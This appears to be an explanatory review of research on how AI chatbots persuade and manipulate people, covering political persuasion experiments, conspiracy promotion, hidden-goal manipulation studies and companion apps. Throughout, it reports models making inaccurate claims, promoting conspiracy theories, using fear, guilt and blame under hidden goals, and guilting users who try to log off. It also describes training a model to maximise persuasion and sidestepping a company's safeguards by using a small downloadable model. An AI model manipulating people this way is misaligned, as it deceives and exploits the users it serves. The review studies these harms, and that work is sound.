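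*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that support fell when viewers suspected an image was artificial. In one of its experiments, 1,494 Americans read a call to action on its own, with a realistic AI image of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, or with the same image and a label saying that AI had made it. People who suspect an unlabelled image may already be more sceptical about climate change, so the randomly assigned label allows a fairer comparison than suspicion alone. Fake disaster images may reduce trust in a real cause, much as the tearful speakers lost some of their audience's trust.

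There is more research on deepfakes, realistic videos or recordings that AI has made or altered, but little of it is about anger or fear. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* found that videos still affected people's judgements after a warning that the videos were fake. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* found eight studies in which deepfakes affected beliefs. In one, a video of a politician saying something disrespectful lowered viewers' opinion of the politician. In another, viewers' attitudes towards a politician worsened even though they didn't find the video credible.

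That last result suggests that a fake video can change an opinion without first changing a belief. The disrespectful statement may have changed opinions by making viewers angry, but it also gave them a reason to dislike the politician, so we can't tell from the effect on opinion how much was due to anger.

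## How persuasive are AI chatbots, and what makes them so?

In experiments that pay people to discuss politics with an AI chatbot, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moves their opinions by around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Such conversations have outperformed written messages, campaign adverts and expert debaters who had to type. Much of the effect seems to come from the number of factual claims a chatbot can make, and the more persuasive chatbots tend to get more of them wrong. But opinions hardly moved when a chatbot could argue its case only if the subject came up in everyday use.

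### Conversations and written messages

The largest experiments come from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and four universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

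Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than its messages did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Part of the advantage may come from length, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A study without thousands of participants can easily miss a gap of 3 points, so the two results may not conflict.

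A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In later experiments with newer models, the same researchers followed up with participants after five to ten months and found that an initial shift of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9.

### Compared with people and adverts

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. However, the search for studies ended in May 2025, seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3. Results also varied a lot between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular model or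 format is.

Newer models have become more persuasive than people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted with either a model or a person trying to change their mind. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than members of the public did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did worse than the debaters.

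Chatbots are also more persuasive than adverts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their figures aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

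On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was about 5.9. That comparison is weaker because the video failed to load, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier experiment. Both comparisons also set a video of a minute or less against a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. A campaign might be able to show its video many times for each conversation it manages to start.

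Opinions about candidates have been harder to change in some elections than in others. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, which they report in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Each chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates. In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, puts the number of participants in that experiment at more than 2,300.

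| Country | Candidate | Extra intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares people who talked to the candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot became only 2.1 points more likely than before to say they would vote for her. The American effects may be smaller because most voters had long since made up their minds about Trump.

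In the United States, each chatbot also made its own candidate's supporters about 2 points more likely, on a 0 to 100 scale, to say they would vote. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift in Americans' views remained weeks later.

### Size, training and personal details

If bigger models were much more persuasive, the companies and governments that can afford them would have a large advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than that gap.

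They also tested post-training designed to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 drafts. This added 2.3 points for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models like GPT-4o. With the reward model, a small version of Llama matched or beat the older, much larger version of GPT-4o.

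Another method, training Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, made no detectable difference.

The reward model's gain in persuasiveness is easy to obtain, and it matters more for misuse than the effect of model size. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot can avoid a large company's safeguards by downloading a small model and training it to persuade.

Personal details helped much less than many people fear. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender, education and party. On average, this added 0.43 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. That fits Argyle and colleagues' result, though participants in a live conversation volunteer a good deal about themselves anyway, and a chatbot can respond to what they say without knowing their age. The study also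 tested only tailoring to individuals, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit from choosing which groups to approach.

### Eight ways to argue

Each model in the British experiments received one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to:

- give many facts and pieces of evidence;
- tell stories;
- show that other people agreed;
- appeal to the listener's own moral values, a technique called moral reframing;
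- draw out the listener's views before arguing, known as deep canvassing;
- use rhetorical techniques drawn from debates in Parliament;
- choose freely from all of these.

The instruction to use facts moved opinion most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did worse than the basic one.

None of the eight strategies was an appeal to anger or fear. Stories and parliamentary rhetoric can arouse both, but the researchers didn't isolate those emotions. Moral reframing is the closest to moral outrage, but it doesn't require blaming anyone. For example, a model can tell a conservative that clean rivers are part of the nation's heritage. The experiments therefore can't show that angry or frightening appeals fail.

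Facts can frighten people too. A chatbot instructed to use evidence might terrify its listener by listing 20 statistics about knife crime. As with the warning about the failed dam, the emotion would come from the claims rather than the wording. The experiment showed that a strategy based on facts works well, but not how much of its effect comes from the emotions those facts provoke.

### Why facts seemed to work

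Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims also produced larger shifts in opinion, with a correlation of 0.76. The analysis compared only eight instructions across a few sets of conversations, so the credible interval was wide (0.05 to 0.99), compatible with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one. The slope estimate was more precise, with each additional claim associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

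However, the instructions differed in more than the number of claims. A model asked to tell a story will not only leave out statistics but also change its tone, pace and structure.

In the contest with the debaters, the models normally replied within a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54. As a more direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed a model down and shortened its replies to match the debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, its effect dropped by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had since practised against the AI. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

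This experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The model lost about 0.17 points for each of the 25 claims removed, roughly half the earlier rate, so each extra claim probably adds less as the total grows. The experiment also doesn't show whether AI would beat the debaters face to face, where they could talk much faster than they can type.

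Other evidence on facts is mixed. Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this cut the effect on intended votes for Poilievre from 9.8 points to about 2.9, but the effect did not clearly drop for Carney or either Polish candidate. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general.

The fact-based instruction from the British experiments showed no overall benefit in this study. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In a model's ratings of each conversation, the use of named sources and numbers had no detectable link with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive link, and rebutting the other person's views had the strongest negative one.

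The causation in those links may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest an action to someone who already agrees and to rebut someone who doesn't. But the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the drop for GPT-5 is hard to dismiss. Newer models may supply enough facts without being told to, and asking for more could displace whatever else they do well. Packing a conversation with facts is therefore a good explanation of why the models of early 2025 were persuasive, but a less reliable way to make later models persuasive.

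### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, according to a model that checked them using web searches and whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive mostly lowered that share. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. Using the reward model lowered Llama's accuracy by about 2 points.

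The drop in the share of accurate claims understates the increase in falsehoods, because the number of claims also rose. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which about nine or ten would have been inaccurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which perhaps two were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that lying is not what makes these chatbots persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

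If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a developer can insist on accuracy without losing much persuasive power. But false claims don't persuade noticeably worse either, so an operator who doesn't care about accuracy has little reason to improve it. Listeners are unlikely to demand that they do. In the experiments with debaters, listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

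The study's most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims these chatbots made were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A more demanding test is to have a model argue for something that is almost certainly false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for it or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

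| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Belief is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard model's safeguards made almost no difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The model that promoted conspiracies was agreeing with something participants already half believed, and they rated it as more informative and less adversarial than the model that debunked conspiracies.

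Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly intact. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. A model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side, and checking each claim separately won't catch this.

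Debunking caused large changes in belief more often than promotion did, which the averages don't show. With the safeguards removed, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion mostly persuaded people that the theory might be partly true. The new beliefs were also easily reversed. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, those corrections came straight away, and a real propagandist wouldn't provide any.

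The fourth experiment compared newer models and asked people to write a social media post about the theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

The effects on sharing did not match the effects on belief. Debunking cut the share of people who said they would post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points. For the three models that promoted the theories effectively, that share rose by between 4 and 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they publicly endorse than about what they privately suspect. Emotional wording can have the opposite effect, helping a post spread while making people believe it less.

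The study had no control group that chatted about something else. Costello and colleagues argue that earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in such groups. The study's participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the results don't show that a chatbot could convince a firm sceptic.

### Getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured people's opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), British participants could sign a real petition under their own name after talking to a model. In the second of two experiments, which had 9,950 participants, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The petitions covered subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

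One of the eight strategies in this experiment was for the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid images and presenting the issue as an injustice. All eight strategies increased signing. The fact-based one had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points, and a combination of all of them had the largest, at 23.7. The outrage strategy's effect was somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

Appeals to outrage can get signatures, probably about as well as most of the alternatives. But the strategy mixed anger with sympathy, and many people who sign a petition about pigs may feel more pity than anger. The experiment didn't include a strategy based on fear.

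The strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across eight strategies in this experiment and 15 combinations of model and instruction in an earlier one, the two effects were essentially uncorrelated, though with so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The effects also differed by group, with opinions changing mostly among people who didn't already support the petition and signing rising mostly among those who did. An angry appeal that doesn't change opponents' minds could still help a campaign if it gets supporters to act.

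Facts can also move people to act. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model instructed to explain what donations achieve raised giving by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. People also rated the model higher for stirring their emotions. This fits the idea that a factual appeal can also be an emotional one, but they rated the model higher on everything else too, so the rating may just reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

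### Would it work outside an experiment?

The main objection to all this evidence is that the participants had agreed to talk. Researchers paid them to discuss an assigned political subject with a chatbot, whereas a voter scrolling through a feed has many other things to look at and can leave at any time. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a summary in Nature Asia (2025).

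Some evidence suggests that these results don't depend entirely on participants being paid or wanting to please the researchers. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could stop after two exchanges and still collect their full fee, but they continued for seven on average. The small shift that lasted five to ten months is also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid. None of this shows that people would choose to spend nine minutes with a chatbot that argues with them about rail fares, and Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to do so a critical bottleneck.

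One possible way around that bottleneck is to hide the persuasion inside an assistant that people use for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment that recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom chatbot app with web search and voice. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers split the users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

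The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Both results came from the same pool of people, so the gap can't be due to survey volunteers being unusually easy to persuade. The gap came from the difference in situation. In the hidden-persuasion group, the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among users who did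 see its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might lose both customers and influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people were harder to persuade about economics when they saw the chatbot as politically biased.

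The field experiment has limits. Velez and colleagues paid users to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more openings for persuasion than normal use would, but they deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and gave it no special training in persuasion. They tested only one fairly obscure policy and did not test angry or frightening appeals. Their result is weak evidence about a campaign's chatbot that texts voters first, or about a user who asks a chatbot how to vote. Such requests are rare, though. The paper cites Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

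The experiment suggests that a chatbot's main difficulty is getting people to start a conversation about politics. An operator might draw them in with infuriating posts in their feeds, then persuade them with facts. None of these experiments tested that combination.

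## Do chatbots use appeals to fear and blame, and do these appeals work?

In everyday conversations, chatbots rely mostly on logic and make fewer negative emotional appeals than people do. They use fear, blame and guilt more when someone gives them a hidden goal, and much more when someone tells them to manipulate people. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the extra manipulation had no detectable effect on opinions about public policy, though it changed some choices about money and health. People were less likely to change their views when the model appealed to fear or guilt, but the model may have used those appeals mostly on people who were already resisting.

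### What chatbots do without being asked

Most persuasion experiments tell the chatbot to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models and gave that instruction in only some of them, to see what happens without it. Language models played both the chatbot and the user. The conversations started from questions people had posted on Reddit about politics, marketing, mental health and how things work. Another model then checked the replies for 40 persuasion techniques.

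When they were not instructed to persuade, the chatbots appealed to logic in 69% of their replies. Negative emotional appeals were 10.3 percentage points more common in human answers to the same Reddit posts than in the chatbots' replies, and only the humans made threats.

However, the human answers were the ten most upvoted comments on each post, and Reddit users may upvote emotional comments more. The comparison is therefore between chatbots and popular Reddit comments, which may be angrier or more alarming than what most people would write.

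The study also defines persuasion very broadly. For example, telling a depressed student that 20 million American adults have had the same experience counts as a persuasion technique, because it shows that others are in the same position. All but three of the 7,657 chatbot replies contained at least one technique, but with such a broad definition, this is not evidence that chatbots constantly manipulate people.

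When told to be persuasive, the models used even more logic. They also encouraged users to reflect in only 3.7% of replies, a drop of 17.6 percentage points. A chatbot can put more pressure on someone without frightening them, by no longer inviting them to think it over.

### Giving Gemini a hidden goal

The most detailed evidence on manipulation comes from Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people. Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India).

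Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a policy, such as reforming farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks.

The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

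- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as moving people towards the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Hidden goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use those tactics. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards.** Participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to the model.

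People in the first two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Everyone then gave their view again and faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the other studies, they could ask to speak to an adviser, and could invest bonus money or give some up for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

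### How often the model manipulated

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative tactics, which they call cues:

- appealing to fear;
- appealing to guilt;
- "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blaming someone;
- making people doubt the information around them;
- making people doubt their own perception or memory;
- making false promises;
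- pressing people to conform;
- creating false urgency or scarcity.

An appeal to fear counted only if it exaggerated or invented a danger, so accurate warnings did not count. Of the eight categories, "othering and maligning" is the closest to moral outrage, but a reply can blame a group without making the reader angry.

Researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy studies. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common cues were fear, othering and maligning, and guilt.

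This is consistent with the finding that chatbots mostly use logic. The DeepMind researchers counted only manipulative cues, so appeals to fear can be common among those cues and still be rare compared with ordinary argument.

At a rate of 8.8% per reply, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one cue if cues occurred at random, compared with 84% when the model was instructed to manipulate. The true shares are probably lower because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

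The researchers also simulated conversations, with a model playing the participant. When the chatbot was told only to help the person decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. This rose to 22.3% when the chatbot had a hidden goal, and to 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The goal alone seems to produce a good deal of the manipulation, so a company that tells a chatbot to sell one product, without saying how, may get some manipulation it didn't ask for.

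The counts come from a language model that judged each reply. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples. On a harder set of replies, most of which an earlier version had flagged as manipulative, it agreed with ordinary people only 57% of the time. Experts didn't agree closely with either the model or ordinary people on the harder replies. The large gap in rates between the groups is probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain, partly because people disagree about when a warning becomes an exaggeration.

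### Did the manipulation work?

The table shows the share of people with each outcome, based on the paper's counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or leaning towards the promoted side and moved at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
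|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
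| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, talking to the model changed more minds than reading the cards did, but instructions to manipulate made no significant difference. The gap in the share who changed sides was about 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a moderate benefit from the instructions is still possible.

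Instructions to manipulate made a significant difference to three of the 12 outcomes across the three subjects: strengthened preferences in finance, and both measures of preference in health. They made no significant difference to any of the six measures of behaviour.

The health results should be interpreted cautiously because the model with only a hidden goal did unusually badly, strengthening fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 in the health studies, compared with 4.32 in the policy studies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also the most persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. The manipulative model strengthened no more people's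 preferences than the cards did, but it persuaded more people to change sides.

We can't attribute its advantage in finance and health to fear or blame, because the researchers didn't count cues in those studies and we don't know which tactics the model used. The rule against deception also applied only to the model with just a hidden goal, so the other model could make false promises. A false promise about a fund's returns might persuade an investor without any emotional appeal.

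People don't seem to have noticed the manipulation much. In the policy studies, they rated the manipulative model 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other model 4.25. They rated the manipulative model only slightly lower for balance, at 3.50 compared with 3.70. User complaints may therefore be a poor way to detect a manipulative chatbot.

The results also differed by country. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit to an action, even though their existing views strengthened less often. A company that tested its chatbot only on Americans could underestimate its effect on behaviour elsewhere.

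*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the research, illustrates the danger with an AI model that uses fear to push someone into a harmful health decision. In the research, the model tested was least effective on health. But King warns that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and choosing between two invented sleeping tablets is very different from deciding about chemotherapy.

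### Why fear went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also tested which cues were associated with changes in belief and behaviour. Some were associated with more change, but appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. The paper's text gives the direction of these associations but not their size, so we can't tell from it whether they are large enough to matter.

Appeals to fear and guilt may backfire, since readers in the earlier experiments often distrusted emotional wording. The results don't show this conclusively, though, because the researchers did not randomly decide which conversations would contain fear. The model chose its tactics as it went along, partly in response to what people said. It may have warned of disaster mainly when people kept objecting, since it had little reason to escalate with those who agreed straight away.

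An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose appeals to fear have no effect, and a chatbot talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn ones. Whatever it says, 60 of the open-minded people and 20 of the stubborn ones will change their view. The chatbot appeals to fear when people resist, so it tries to frighten 10 open-minded people and 50 stubborn ones.

Of the 60 people the chatbot tries to frighten, 16 (27%) change their view, compared with 64 (46%) of the other 140. Fear appeals seem to make the chatbot much less persuasive, even though they have no effect. With slightly different numbers, the same pattern could hide the effect of a fear appeal that works.

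Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In the policy studies, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but had no detectable effect on the outcomes. If fear and guilt backfired badly, the manipulative model should have done worse, unless the other tactics covered by the same instructions made up for it. These results don't support the claim that frightening people makes a chatbot more persuasive about policy, but they don't rule it out.

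A better test would randomly assign some models to use fear and others to use a different tactic. The British petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues came close. Besides the outrage strategy, it tested getting people to imagine how much they would regret failing to act, which also increased signing. This resembles an appeal to guilt, so guilt may work better than the DeepMind correlation suggests, at least for getting signatures. But getting someone to imagine regretting inaction over child poverty isn't necessarily manipulative, because the regret may be reasonable.

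### Spotting manipulation doesn't predict its effect

DeepMind's main conclusion is that a model's tendency to manipulate is a poor guide to how well it changes beliefs or behaviour. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from conversations about everyday problems.

In their study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for advice on a question such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or promoting risky investments. Others had a hidden aim meant to help the user, or no hidden aim. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

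The researchers then scored every conversation with existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation (between −0.05 and 0.04) with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

This test is hard to pass because the researchers measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, so the measure included people who moved away from the model's position and people who were careless with the slider. The methods also didn't score fear separately. Still, the conversations contained some information that the detectors missed. When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict how far each belief would move, the predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes. Some of that accuracy may come from the starting ratings,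 which the models also saw, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only a hidden goal steered people towards harmful options nearly as well as chatbots given explicit psychological strategies. This fits the DeepMind results on policy. A chatbot that gives one-sided advice without frightening or blaming language could therefore pass a safety test that searches for such language.

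Measuring how well persuasion works takes many human participants, so some developers test it on other models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten recently released models could change other models' opinions. They concluded that current reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are significantly better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier generations. They also developed a training method that makes models harder to persuade and cut shifts in their opinions by up to 62%.

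These tests may help protect AI systems from one another, but they are weak evidence about people. Even the DeepMind simulations, which copied the human studies, produced manipulative cues at more than twice the rate seen with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently. The researchers could also give the model harsher instructions when no human would read the replies.

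### Guilt when the user says goodbye

The DeepMind studies didn't cover companionship or romance, where a user may already care what the chatbot seems to feel. For companion apps, which let people chat with an AI friend or partner, the more relevant outcome may be whether the user stays.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how AI companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user on apps including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the companion, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They identified six types of emotional manipulation in the apps' responses.

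One type, called emotional neglect, implies that leaving would hurt the companion. Another uses fear of missing out and hints at a benefit if the user stays. A third presses the user to answer questions. Emotional neglect is a clear appeal to guilt, and a manipulative one on Noggle's account, since a person who closes an app to go to bed has done nothing wrong. Fear of missing out has less to do with fear in the usual sense, since a companion that hints at a secret may keep someone talking out of curiosity.

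Because a model played the user, this test measures the chatbot's tendency to use these appeals, not their effect on people. The appeals would work if they made people stay longer, which requires no change of belief. Someone can think the companion's sadness is absurd and still send three more messages to avoid feeling rude. A tactic that fails to change anyone's opinion about farm subsidies could therefore still hold their attention.

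## Can an AI system learn to provoke outrage without being told to?

An AI system can learn to provoke outrage without being told to if outrage gets reactions and developers reward the system for getting them. The result depends heavily on which reactions they reward. In simulations, models trained to win votes used more populist language, and models trained on user approval learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful plans. There is less evidence from real audiences, and it is more mixed. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update whose faults included fuelling users' anger, but models that learned from Reddit votes often became less toxic.

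### The best of 12 posts

Suppose a campaign group asks a model for 12 versions of a post about the closure of a public swimming pool. Some give the closing date and the cost of repairs, while others accuse the mayor of betraying local children. The group shows each version to a few thousand people and keeps the one that gets the most engagement, without considering its tone. If angrier versions tend to get more engagement, the chosen version will tend to be angrier than the average one, even though nobody asked for anger.

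The size of this effect depends on how far the winner beats the average version and how closely outrage and engagement go together. If engagement scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that outrage and engagement have a correlation of 0.3 and a straight-line relationship. A version that is one standard deviation more engaging will then be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations more outraged. The winner's expected outrage is therefore

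0.3 × 1.63 ≈ 0.49

standard deviations above the mean. A calm post can still win, but the winner will be angrier than the average version about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the group chose at random.

Repeating the selection makes the posts angrier still. If the model writes 12 new versions of the winner, and they vary as much as before, the next winner will be angrier by another 0.49 standard deviations on average. After five rounds the total increase is about 2.4 standard deviations, which makes the winner angrier than 99% of the versions the model would have written at the start. The group could also train the model on the winners, which might make its posts about other subjects angrier too.

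Real gains would probably be smaller. New versions may drift back towards the model's usual style, and readers may tire of angry posts. Clicks from a small audience also depend partly on luck. If measured engagement had a correlation of only 0.5 with a post's true appeal, the gain per round would fall from 0.49 to 0.24.

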